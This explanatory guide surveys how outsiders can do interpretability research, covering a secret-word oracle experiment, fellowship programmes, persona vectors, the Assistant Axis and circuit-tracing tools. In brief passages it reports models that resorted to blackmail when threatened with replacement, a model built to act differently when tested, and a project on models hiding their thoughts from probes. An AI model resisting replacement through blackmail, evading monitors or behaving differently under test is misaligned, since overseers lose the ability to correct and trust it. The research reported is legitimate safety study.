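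The next step is to give each model a conversation that hints at another model's secret. For example, the contributor would have the gold model write hints, such as "It is a precious metal", and then give that conversation to the moon model as if the moon model had written the hints. With 20 models and 20 conversations, this gives 380 mismatched pairs.

| Oracle's usual answer for the moon model reading hints about gold | What it would mean |
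|---|---|
| "Moon" | The oracle reports something the model learned in training |
| "Gold" | The oracle recovers the text, or reports the model's own guess from the hints |
| The same word for every model and conversation | The oracle is guessing |

The second result is ambiguous because the moon model can understand the hints too, so "gold" may be a correct report of its activation. An ordinary Gemma that reads the hints will probably say "gold" as well. In that case, a high score on matched conversations, where the gold model reads its own hints, would be poor evidence that an explainer is useful.

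Ten answers for each combination of model and conversation make 4,000 answers. Generating them would take about six hours on one H100 at the speed of the Emory study, which generated much longer responses. With only twenty secret words, a score of 21% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points if the oracle always finds some words and never finds others, so a contributor who wants to compare two explainers should train more Taboo models first.

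Finally, the contributor can check whether the gold model uses what the oracle reads. They would subtract the gold model's average activation from the moon model's on the same prompts, add the difference to the gold model at that layer, and ask it, "Is the word moon?" They would measure the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no", so a vector that only makes the model more likely to write "moon" wouldn't count as a success. As controls, they would use differences between other pairs of Taboo models, scaled to the same length.

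If the gold model now accepts "moon" and rejects "gold", and the controls have no such effect, the oracle has read information that helps determine the model's behaviour. If nothing changes, the oracle may still have named the word correctly, but the secret that affects the model's behaviour could be stored in other layers.

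## How mentored research programmes connect outsiders with laboratories

Mentored programmes pair beginners with established researchers, many of them at frontier laboratories, for a few months of supervised work. An outsider could run the secret-word experiment alone on a rented GPU, but a beginner may not know which controls an experienced reader would ask for, or whether anybody needs the answer.

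MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is an independent non-profit with offices in Berkeley and London. Its participants compared autoencoder probes with simpler ones on 113 datasets, worked on a probe that detects invented names and citations, and helped build a model that writes type hints when it is being tested.

### From application to extension at MATS

MATS says its summer 2026 round was the largest so far, with places for 120 fellows and 100 mentors. A year earlier there were 98 fellows and 57 mentors, and 115 people had applied to be mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*. Some mentors work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and others at the UK's AI Security Institute or non-profits such as Redwood Research.

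Applications to MATS for a 19 January 2027 start were due by 6 September 2026. MATS first asks for two references, two answers of about 200 to 600 words and a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Applicants who pass and want to do experimental work then take one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill. The coding assessment takes three to five hours.

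Applicants choose among the streams only after these tests. Each stream has one or more mentors and a research agenda. Mentors read the applications to their own streams and often hold interviews or set another work test. They then rank the applicants, the applicants rank the streams, and a matching process combines the two sets of rankings.

The main programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks, normally at 40 hours a week. Each fellow meets a mentor for at least an hour a week, which over 12 weeks can mean as little as 12 hours with a mentor for 480 hours of work. Much of a mentor's influence must therefore come from a few decisions, such as which problem to choose and when to abandon it. Most fellows also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who follows their progress and helps when they get stuck. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan halfway through and present their results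 at a symposium at the end.

Twelve weeks is often too short to finish a paper. Fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS says it recently accepted about 80% of applicants. The share of all fellows who stay on is lower, because some never apply.

MATS pays a higher stipend for winter 2027 than it did for summer 2026. Dhan, who works at MATS, gave the summer terms as a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. The winter stipend is $6,400 a month, or $19,200 in total, with free housing and meals. The winter computing budget is less clear. MATS's application page lists $24,000, but its announcement of the same round on the forum LessWrong lists up to $16,000 a month for technical tracks and $8,000 for the rest. Three months at $8,000 make $24,000, so the application page may show only the lower of the two limits.

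If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, $16,000 buys about 5,300 hours, enough to repeat the Emory study's sweep of all 53 traits on Qwen3-8B ten times in a month. Few projects that suit outsiders need that much, so the stipend and the mentor probably matter more to outsiders than the computing budget.

### Who chooses the problem

Nanda has applicants do research before he accepts them. In a recent round, they spent about 12 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice and sent him a write-up. MATS bans applicants from using language models in its general application unless a form allows them, but Nanda recommends them for this task because he wants to see how people would really work.

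Neel Nanda invites about 32 applicants to a paid, five-week online exploration phase that ends with two weeks of full-time research in pairs. About eight of them go on to the main programme, where he supervises each pair for an hour and a half a week. For summer 2026, the application deadline was 23 December 2025. The exploration phase ran from 2 February to 6 March and the main programme from 1 June to 21 August (Ha, 2025, *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*), so a successful applicant had to plan up to eight months ahead.

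Two weeks of research is better evidence of ability than an interview, and selecting people this way has let in beginners, including five of Nanda's eight fellows in one cohort who had little experience of interpretability. But about three quarters of the people who complete the exploration phase don't get a place with him. The phase is also hard to combine with a job, and most of its events take place in the early evening in Britain, which is the middle of the night in much of Asia.

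Mentors in the "megastream" instead share one application, and Anthropic opens the programme with a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects. Fellows can pitch ideas too. They have about a week to try out projects before they submit their preferences, and from the second week each works on an assigned project. The primary mentor, usually the person who pitched the project, is the main decision-maker at important milestones.

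In some streams the mentor assigns the topic. The mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks set the direction and let fellows decide how to pursue it. Arthur Conmy, who supervises interpretability work, talks through ideas with each fellow but likes to be closely involved. He says he can steer a project more easily than he can teach someone to work fast, so a fast programmer with little experience choosing problems might do well with him.

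An assigned topic saves time in a twelve-week programme, where fellows might otherwise spend a week trying out projects. But it gives them less practice in choosing a problem, the skill that matters most in a later, unsupervised project. Someone who already has an idea, such as a test of why certain questions are anti-steerable, can develop it in an application to Nanda or pitch it in the megastream.

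### Anthropic, OpenAI and SPAR

*This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) reports that the Anthropic Fellows Program began with 10 to 15 places. The program has since had more than 200 fellows. They work full-time for four months on projects that Anthropic's researchers pitch and the fellows then shape with their mentors. The stipend is $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month. This is more than two and a half times the cash that MATS pays, though MATS also covers housing. Each fellow also gets about $15,000 a month for computing and other research costs.

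This funding doesn't include general access to Claude's weights. Anthropic said in its call for the May and July 2026 cohorts that fellows would "primarily use external infrastructure", such as open models and public APIs. Most fellows who study a model's internals therefore use the same models as other outsiders.

OpenAI announced its Safety Fellowship in April 2026 as a pilot running from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. OpenAI (2026) promises fellows a monthly stipend, computing support, mentoring and API credits, but they "will not have internal system access". Interpretability is not among the priority areas it names, although the list is open-ended. Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research* puts the stipend at $3,850 a week and the computing credits at about $15,000 a month. These figures match Anthropic's terms exactly, but the site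 is a news aggregator and OpenAI's own announcement gives no amounts.

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, suits people who can't leave a job or degree. Participants work remotely for three months and choose to commit 5 to 20 hours a week, according to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*. SPAR asks mentors for 2 to 10 hours. A 2025 listing, *Mentor*, described SPAR as volunteer research with compulsory midpoint and final reports.

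The SPAR list for spring 2026 had 137 projects, and most of the mentors came from universities, non-profits and think tanks rather than frontier laboratories. One project was about how well language models can hide their thoughts from probes. Another was about finding steering vectors that control how openly a model reasons in its chain of thought. Both projects could use open models.

| | MATS | Anthropic Fellows | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | SPAR |
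|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals | $3,850 a week | Monthly stipend, amount unconfirmed | Unpaid in 2025 |
| Time | 10–12 weeks, 40 hours a week | 4 months, 40 hours a week | Nearly 5 months | 3 months, 5–20 hours a week |
| Place | Berkeley or London, remote by exception | Berkeley, London, or remote within the US, UK or Canada | Berkeley or remote | Remote |
| Rounds in 2027 | Applications for January have closed | Apply by 18 October 2026 for January | None in the April announcement | Last spring's applications closed on 14 January |

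Some of these dates leave little time. The October deadline comes from Anthropic's latest call, and USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists AI safety as one of five tracks for the January start. MATS also has a separate Residency, which accepts applications until 31 October 2026 for a start in early 2027. The Residency's next application window opens in March. SPAR reviews applications as they arrive, so it advises people to apply early.

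Nationality and residence requirements exclude many candidates. MATS can arrange a J-1 visa for non-Americans who go to Berkeley, but it offers no visa support for London, and people on a J-1 visa can't participate part-time. Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows, who need the right to work full-time in the United States, Britain or Canada and must live there during the programme. A graduate in Nairobi or Jakarta without that right can't become an Anthropic fellow, but could apply to MATS or work remotely through SPAR.

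The programmes also have few places. In their calls for applications, neither MATS nor Anthropic says how many people apply, so candidates can't work out their chances. MATS says it routinely accepts people who have applied several times before, which suggests a single rejection is weak evidence about somebody's ability.

### Persona vectors, from pitch to paper

The Emory and EPFL groups extracted vectors for rudeness and other traits using a procedure from an Anthropic Fellows project. Its paper, *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, lists Runjin Chen first among a team from Anthropic, the University of Texas at Austin, the University of California, Berkeley, and Constellation, which runs the fellows' workspace in Berkeley. Anthropic's mentors normally pitch ideas to fellows, so the project probably began with one.

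Chen and colleagues wanted a method that needs only a trait and a description of it. Their automated pipeline uses these to write pairs of opposing system prompts and a set of questions, then computes the vector as the usual difference of means. They ran their experiments on open models such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, according to VentureBeat's *New persona vectors from Anthropic*.

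The main new results concerned training. When further training changed a model's character, intentionally or not, the change correlated strongly with a shift in the model's activations along the corresponding vector. One remedy, subtracting the vector after training, worked but could damage other abilities. The Decoder reports that Anthropic itself thinks this makes the model less intelligent.

The researchers therefore also tried adding the unwanted vector during training. If the training data contain many flattering answers, the weights normally change until the model flatters too. When the added vector already pushes the model towards flattery, the weights need to change less to fit the data, so much of the flattery should disappear when the researchers remove the vector. VentureBeat reports that this method preserved the model's general abilities better than subtracting the vector only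 after training.

They also used the vectors to check data before training. A measure called projection difference estimates how far a dataset will push a model towards a trait. In real conversations, it identified examples that promote flattery or false claims but that a language model judge had missed.

Other people could build on the work largely because Anthropic published the code. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) has a section on persona vectors, which describes a follow-up study with ten vectors, two for each of the "Big Five" personality dimensions. Researchers can add these vectors together to control several traits at once.

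Another follow-up from the programmes, *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), studies how far a chat model can drift from its usual character as a helpful assistant, using three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). Its first author, Christina Lu, had links to MATS, the Anthropic Fellows Program and Oxford, and three of her co-authors worked at Anthropic.

For each of 275 roles, such as a jester, an editor or a ghost, they wrote five system prompts and put the same 240 questions to the model under each one. That gives 1,200 responses per role. A judge model removed the responses that were out of character, and the average activation over the rest became the role's vector. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the model's average activation when it answers as itself, $\bar h_{0}$, and the average of the role vectors, $\bar r$:

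$$a = \bar h_0 - \bar r.$$

A model's projection on this axis fell when users were emotionally distressed or pressed it to reflect on its own nature, and harmful or strange answers became more likely. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. To prevent this, the researchers stopped the projection from leaving its normal range. If $\hat a$ is the axis scaled to length 1 and $\tau$ is the lower edge of that range, the rule amounts to

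$$h \leftarrow h + \max(0,\ \tau - \hat a^\top h)\,\hat a.$$

An activation inside the range stays the same, and one just below it barely moves, unlike under the fixed-target rule in the honesty experiment. Lu and colleagues report fewer harmful answers and no loss of capability. An outsider could check for losses in abilities that Lu's team did not test, as Raj did for other vectors.

None of these experiments required a closed model, so an independent researcher could have done them. The connection with Anthropic mattered more after the experiments. The company suggested it would use persona vectors on future versions of Claude, which no outsider can do. An outsider with the same result might have had trouble getting the company's attention.

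A mentor at one laboratory can't prevent another laboratory from reaching the same result first. In May 2025, researchers in the same programme were looking for the autoencoder latents that make a model broadly malicious after it is trained on bad advice in a narrow domain. They stopped when they learned of similar work at OpenAI, but still published their partial results and the autoencoders for two open models.

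### Rules on authorship and publication

A fellow's career may depend on who is listed as first author and whether the paper is published. The programme pages of MATS, Anthropic and OpenAI include no rules on authorship, confidentiality, or review by the mentor's employer before publication. The agreements that fellows sign may include such rules, but applicants can't compare them in advance.

MATS comes closest to a statement on authorship. It says projects in the megastream usually lead to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author, but it doesn't guarantee this. Anthropic says fellows should aim for a public output. OpenAI expects "a substantial research output", such as a paper, benchmark or dataset, but doesn't say who decides whether to publish it.

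A mentor's employer may not be involved in the project. One SPAR mentor at RAND, a research organisation, says that he is mentoring in a personal capacity and that RAND does not endorse the project. Participants in such a project could be freer to publish but could lack the employer's help.

Before accepting a place, a fellow should ask who decides the order of authors, whether a company can delay or block a paper, and who may continue the project if the mentor changes jobs. A company has less reason to object if the fellow works only on open models, because the fellow then has less confidential information to reveal. The questions matter more if the project tests products made by the mentor's company, because the results may embarrass the company.

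### What happens to fellows afterwards

MATS reports that 75% of the people who finished before 2026 now work in AI safety or security. In its call for summer 2026, it gave the share as 80%, but that figure covered only people who had finished before 2025. MATS also reports that 10% of its alumni have co-founded start-ups in the field. It counts 631 alumni, more than 215 publications and over 17,000 citations.

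Anthropic's figures have changed more. In its call with a January 2026 deadline, Anthropic said that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. By the middle of the year, the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* applied the 80% to only one earlier cohort, which Rumage identifies as the first. For that cohort of 15, 80% would be 12 people. In its latest call, Anthropic says that over 65% of all fellows have published work.

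This doesn't mean that later fellows are worse, because they have had less time to publish, and a paper can be produced without being published. The job figures aren't directly comparable either. Anthropic used to say that over 40% of fellows received a full-time offer, and now says that over 35% joined the company, which leaves out anyone who turned an offer down.

A larger difficulty is that these programmes choose people who would probably have done well without them. Somebody who passes a reasoning test, a coding test and an interview with a researcher at Google DeepMind is likely to find work in the field anyway. For example, in one round, five candidates who did not get past Nanda's exploration phase found other MATS mentors, and he helped eight to ten of the rejected candidates write papers.

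The programmes also collect and publish these numbers themselves, and they decide what counts as working in AI safety. Citations are easier for others to check, but a few well-known papers can account for most of them. None of the figures measures how much a programme changed anyone's career.

MATS could measure the effect of a place with a lottery. In each round, mentors could identify 30 applicants they were unable to rank and draw lots for 15 places. After four rounds, each group would have 60 people. The standard error of the difference between the two groups' success rates would be at most 9 percentage points, so a difference of 20 points would be fairly convincing. Some applicants who lost the draw would enter another programme or reapply, which would make the effect of a place look smaller than it is. MATS could reduce this problem by recording what those applicants did and comparing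 the groups after one year as well as after three.

The content of the papers is better evidence than their number, but it shows only what the programmes produce, not whether the work would have happened without them. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), a team that included Nanda and people from both MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training a model on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in its activations. Simple tools can identify the subject from these biases. The finding matters to other researchers because many model organisms are trained this way, so an auditing method that succeeds on one may be detecting traces that a model with a naturally acquired secret would lack.

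### Agendas that laboratories set

Anthropic pays the fellows in its programme, its employees propose the projects, and the projects have to fit its research priorities. In its call for the 2026 cohorts, Anthropic also sought people interested in a full-time job there. The programme is therefore partly a way to recruit, and a fellow who hopes for an offer has a reason not to argue too much about the choice of problem.

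Critics of OpenAI's fellowship objected instead to its timing. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* notes that the company announced it hours after The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment and AGI-readiness teams, which had worked on the risks of very advanced AI. The timing does not show that the fellowship replaces those teams. But fellows without access to internal systems could not do the same work, since they can't examine an unreleased model or see how the company trains it.

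Fellows have published unwelcome results despite the influence of laboratories. Two MATS projects found weaknesses in Anthropic's natural language autoencoders and in the advantage it had reported for autoencoder probes. Anthropic's own fellows tested 16 models from several companies in simulated offices and reported that models threatened with replacement resorted to blackmail and other harmful acts.

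These examples include only projects that someone pitched. Laboratory staff know which problems trouble them in practice, and that knowledge is one of the main things a fellow gains. But they are less likely to propose testing their employer's safety claims or studying a method they have given up on. Mentors at universities and non-profits can propose some of these projects, and a contributor who finds no mentor for a question can still pursue it through open tools, prizes and grants, which don't require admission to a programme.

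## Collaboration through open tools, shared replications, prizes and grants

Outsiders who aren't on a programme can still build on a laboratory's work when the laboratory releases its tools. The best-documented example is circuit tracing, a method Anthropic published in March 2025. Within five months, people at five organisations had written open code for it, replicated some of the results on open models and described where it fails.

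### How circuit tracing works

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wanted to show the steps by which a model produces its next token. They used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input, using only a few active latents. A per-layer transcoder predicts the output of one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent also contributes to the outputs of all later MLPs.

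The researcher runs the model on one prompt, then holds its attention patterns and rescaling factors at the values they had on that prompt. With these fixed, the input to any latent is a simple sum of contributions from earlier latents, the words of the prompt and the transcoders' errors. Latent $s$ contributes

$$A_{s\to t} = z_s\; e_t^\top J\, d_s$$

to latent $t$, where $z_s$ is the value of $s$, $d_s$ the direction it writes, $e_t$ the direction that $t$ reads, and $J$ the linear map that the frozen model applies in between. An attribution graph draws each latent as a node and each contribution as an arrow. The researcher removes the weak arrows, reads the texts that activate the remaining latents, and groups latents with similar meanings.

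Error nodes in the graph represent what the transcoders failed to predict. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the answer that comes from the prompt's words rather than from these errors, so a score of 0.72 means that 28% of the influence is unexplained.

### Who built the open version

Anthropic's main results came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights are closed. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a version of the tools for open models in May and credited it to two Anthropic fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski. Decode Research, which runs the website Neuronpedia, built an interface that needs no programming. The first graphs for Gemma-2-2B used transcoders that Google DeepMind had already trained and published. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wrote a separate library, and the interpretability company Goodfire wrote its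 own code for internal use.

In August 2025, 18 people from these five organisations published a comparison of their results, *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen et al., 2025). In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Johnny Lin (2025), who created Neuronpedia, says that four teams had divided up the work of building and testing eleven kinds of transcoder, and that Anthropic spent a lot of time helping the other groups implement the method properly. An outsider who only downloads the code may not get that help.

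The teams found that cross-layer transcoders gave better graphs than per-layer ones with the same number of parameters, though the difference was not dramatic. But each latent in a cross-layer transcoder needs a separate output direction for every layer from its own to the last. For the same number of latents, the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B need 26 + 25 + … + 1 = 351 sets of directions instead of 26, or 13.5 times as many.

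They also published attempts that failed. In one, they replaced GPT-2's MLPs with transcoders. Further training brought the modified model's predictions closer to the original's, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705. Results like this are rarely enough for a paper, but publishing them can keep other groups from using compute on the same idea.

### What other groups reproduced

In the best-known example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and appeared to work out "Texas" first and then "Austin". In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) found the same intermediate step in Gemma-2-2B and tested it by intervention. They multiplied the Texas latents by −4 and set latents for California, found with a prompt about Oakland, to ten times their original values. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento"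 became the most likely answer at 30%.

Lindsey and colleagues also found paths in Gemma that lead from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas. These paths could explain the remaining 9%, but so could Texas latents that the researchers missed.

In a second example, Gemma continued a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, and the graph contained separate latents for basketball and for Spanish. Multiplying the Spanish latents by −2 made the model continue in English, still about basketball.

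Goodfire repeated an older experiment in which GPT-2 has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. The company thinks its results validate the method, but they differ from the circuit that earlier researchers had described. Many of the transcoder latents apply only in narrow cases, such as years that end in a number close to 11. One favours even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. Lindsey and colleagues think the narrowness probably comes from training the transcoders to keep few latents active, in which case it reflects the transcoders more than GPT-2.

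These studies are stronger evidence for the method than for Anthropic's particular findings. Some of the original investigations concerned planning and how Claude avoids inventing facts. Lindsey and colleagues admit that the mechanisms in small open models are often less exciting, and nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Where the graphs fell short

Addition is the clearest case where the graphs did not recover an earlier result. Other researchers had found evidence that models place numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry, but the graphs showed something more like a lookup table, with latents for particular combinations of numbers. Like an autoencoder, a transcoder can break a shape such as a helix into pieces and still score well in training.

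Each graph also explains the model's computation on only one prompt. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds numbers in general. Lindsey and colleagues list merging graphs from many prompts as an open problem. In some graphs, so much of the influence came from error nodes that the researchers could not trace the important steps.

Because the method freezes attention, the graphs don't explain why the model moved information from one word to another. Anthropic had proposed an extension that covers attention, but as of August 2025 nobody had reproduced it on an open model. OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, has since developed its own version. In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that anyone could use this version on Neuronpedia to make graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

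The transcoders may also be unnecessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) repeats one of Anthropic's case studies with the model's own neurons and reports similar results. Neurons are usually harder to interpret than latents, so the labelling may take more work, but there are no transcoders to train. If the result holds for other tasks, outsiders could trace circuits in models for which nobody has published transcoders.

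A contributor could test how general the Texas result is. They would choose 40 cities whose state capitals Gemma-2-2B names correctly, and for each one swap in the latents for a different state. To avoid labelling latents by hand, they could select those that are active on a state's name in many sentences. They would record the smallest intervention that changes the answer to the other state's capital, then apply an intervention of the same size to latents for an unrelated subject, such as music.

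If the swap worked for 32 of the 40 cities, the success rate would be 80%, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points. If the swap worked only with tenfold pushes, the latents might be overriding the model's usual computation instead of taking part in it. Hanna and colleagues say the free graphics card on Google Colab, an online service for running code, is enough for this model.

### What the shared tools supply

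| Tool | What it supplies | Models covered | Recent activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | Labelled latents, steering and attribution graphs in a web browser | 40, from GPT-2 Small to DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Newsletter, October 2026 |
| circuit-tracer | Code for attribution graphs and interventions | Models in Hugging Face's Transformers library, if transcoders exist | New type of transcoder, April 2026 |
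| TransformerLens | Code for reading and changing activations | About 9,000 | Version 3.0, April 2026 |
| SAELens | Code for training and loading sparse autoencoders | Depends on the dictionary | New benchmark, April 2026 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Trained autoencoders and transcoders | 10 versions of Gemma 3 | Final weights by January 2026 |
| nnsight and NDIF | Code for changing activations, and remote servers to run it | Any Hugging Face language model with nnsight; those on its servers with NDIF | New circuit-tracer support, January 2026 |
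| interp-engine | Fast experiments on recent models | Over 50 checked | First release, August 2026 |

Neuronpedia is the easiest place to start, because a visitor can type a prompt and get a graph without installing anything. It also holds more than five terabytes of activations, labels and other data for download. Its newsletter, *The Residual Stream*, has appeared every one to three months in 2026. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) published the site's code and data, so someone else could run a copy if the original closed.

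One limit of the free service is that each user can request only 120 explanations an hour from Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, each covering up to 16 tokens. At that rate, explaining 10,000 tokens takes a little over five hours, which is practical for a small study. Researchers can write to ask for a higher limit.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) helps people whose GPUs can't hold a large open model. A researcher writes an experiment with NDIF's library, nnsight, and sends it to NDIF's servers, which run it on a model already loaded in memory and return the results. Researchers can only use models that the servers host, so it helps to check the current list before planning a project. Hanna and colleagues intended to let people trace circuits on these servers too. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues,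 2026) describes a version of circuit-tracer that works with nnsight, which is a step towards this.

Software errors can look like scientific findings. Lin (2026) reports in *Introducing* that Neuronpedia's developers found several incorrect outputs from other tools while checking interp-engine against them, and helped fix the errors. Someone who fails to reproduce a result should therefore run part of the experiment in a second library before publishing the failure. Some methods also allow an exact check. For example, the Jacobian lens should give the same output as the logit lens when the Jacobian is replaced with the identity matrix.

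### EleutherAI and unpaid collaboration

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord and still discusses research in public channels there. A newcomer can read what a project needs and offer to do it, without a reasoning test or an interview. The group trained the Pythia models, which Paulo and Belrose used to compare autoencoders trained with different random seeds.

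Its contribution to circuit tracing shows why a group with few GPUs may build something that a laboratory would not. Researchers usually save activations to disk and shuffle them before training a transcoder. For a billion tokens of Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers and 2,048 entries per activation, the inputs and outputs of every MLP take up

$$10^9 \times 16 \times 2{,}048 \times 2 \times 2\ \text{bytes} \approx 131\ \text{terabytes}.$$

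EleutherAI's training library computes activations as needed and doesn't store them, so it can't shuffle them. Lindsey and colleagues found that skipping the shuffle hardly affected the final transcoder, though it made training less stable.

Anyone can propose a change to the public code, and the maintainers decide whether to accept it. A volunteer who only fixes code may not become an author of the paper that uses it, and should ask at the start what contribution would earn authorship. *The Circuits Research Landscape* lets readers see who did what by marking 11 of its 18 authors as core contributors and naming the writers of each main section. Volunteers also have no mentor who is required to meet them each week, so a project can stall when its most active member finds a job.

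### Replications and small contributions

Some outsiders have begun to organise replication. Zach Goldfine, who was learning interpretability from an online course, built a framework that lets a coding agent repeat a published experiment on several models and submit the results for review. His draft replication of an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts covers six open models with one to nine billion parameters. An agent can run the same test on a seventh model with little extra work, but a mistake in the framework may affect the results for all seven. People may contribute most by checking one replication by hand, including its baselines.

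The survey by Barez and colleagues comes with notebooks that reproduce key findings from the methods it covers. A beginner can compare their own work with these working versions, which helps them tell a bug in their code from a result that fails on a new model.

Neuronpedia lists specific jobs for contributors in its newsletter. In May 2026 it asked for hard-to-game tests of natural language autoencoders, versions of these autoencoders for more models, and an explanation of why they can sometimes label a sparse autoencoder's latents. It asked people not to paste the task into Claude and send back the answer. Without being asked, Michael Kenney, who works in the physical sciences, analyzed attribution graphs with a technique that biologists use to find recurring patterns in networks.

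### Martian's million-dollar prize

The interpretability company Martian has announced a $1 million prize for work on four problems. It thinks that interpretability findings often fail to generalise, engineers rarely find the methods useful, explanations are incomplete, and the methods don't scale to the largest models. Nine researchers, including Nanda, commented on the call before publication.

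Martian focuses on models that write code. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and researchers can follow its variables step by step, so they can often check an explanation against a right answer. The company wants interpretability methods to compete with simple baselines such as prompts and linear probes, not just with each other. It also wants researchers to test whether an intervention leaves unrelated abilities intact, a test many steering vectors would fail.

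Outsiders could have the resources to do some of this work. For example, a contributor could look in one open model for a direction that represents whether a variable in Python code is a number or text. They would then repeat the search in two other models and in JavaScript, and check whether changing the direction makes each model treat the variable differently. Success in all three models would be evidence that the finding generalises, while a failure would show a model or language where it doesn't hold.

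Martian says it will award grants and prizes according to how much progress a paper could make on the four problems. Because this is a matter of judgement rather than a benchmark score, the awards are harder to game, but entrants will also find it harder to estimate their chances.

A prize awarded after the work is done suits people who already have an income. Suppose a project takes three months, the researcher needs $5,000 a month to live on, and a typical award is $50,000. The researcher would need a 30% chance of winning to break even on average, and would have to cover the $15,000 in living expenses first. A university group can enter work it has already paid for.

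### What a grant has to pay for

Computing is a small part of the cost of most projects suitable for outsiders. At $3 an hour for an H100, the three days needed to train ten GPT-2 dictionaries cost $216, and the six-hour secret-word experiment costs $18. Three months of the researcher's time costs far more. Grant applicants are therefore mainly asking for a salary, so the funder has to judge the person as well as the idea.

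Neuronpedia's listed supporters include Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Manifund and Anthropic. The Long Term Future Fund has supported individuals as well as organisations. On Manifund, people describe their projects publicly and donors decide whether to fund them. Manifund publishes recipients' answers to questions about their progress, their next steps and whether others can help. Someone without a supervisor can cite that record as evidence of reliability when applying elsewhere.

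A small replication with public code is probably the best preparation for applying to any of these funders, because it is inexpensive and a reviewer can check it. An applicant can also divide a longer project into stages and specify a result at four weeks that would justify stopping. In a test of deception probes, that might be a failure to reproduce the original result on one model, before the researcher builds new data for five.

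### Dependence on laboratories and maintainers

Outsiders can choose their own questions, but laboratories influence which ones take few resources to study. Gemma Scope 2 provides over 64 million latents for Gemma 3, so a student can study that model without training anything. Google has since released Gemma 4, but Neuronpedia's autoencoders for it come from David Chanin, the main developer of SAELens, rather than from Google. Alibaba has published dictionaries for its Qwen models, and Goodfire has published them for two Llama models (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). These releases make outsiders less dependent on any one laboratory, but someone still has to release the underlying model.

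The tools depend on a few people. TransformerLens, a library that many research projects use, began as Nanda's project and now has two named maintainers, Bryce Meyer and Jonah Larson. Version 3.0, which TransformerLens (2026) describes as the product of more than a year's work, raised the number of supported models from about 200 to 9,000. While that version was in testing, Meyer reported on Manifund that full-time development had funding only until the end of the year.

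This work also brings less recognition than research. Keeping a library compatible with each new model usually doesn't lead to a first-author paper the way finding a new circuit can. Martian's criterion, the progress a paper could make, would also be hard to apply to this work.

Poor maintenance makes old results harder to check. TransformerLens' *Model Tables* warns that the next major version will remove the loading method that earlier code relied on. Anyone who publishes an experiment should record the exact version of every library and save the activations behind the main result. Averaged activations take up little space and could let a later researcher test the experiment's steering vector or probe without running the old software.
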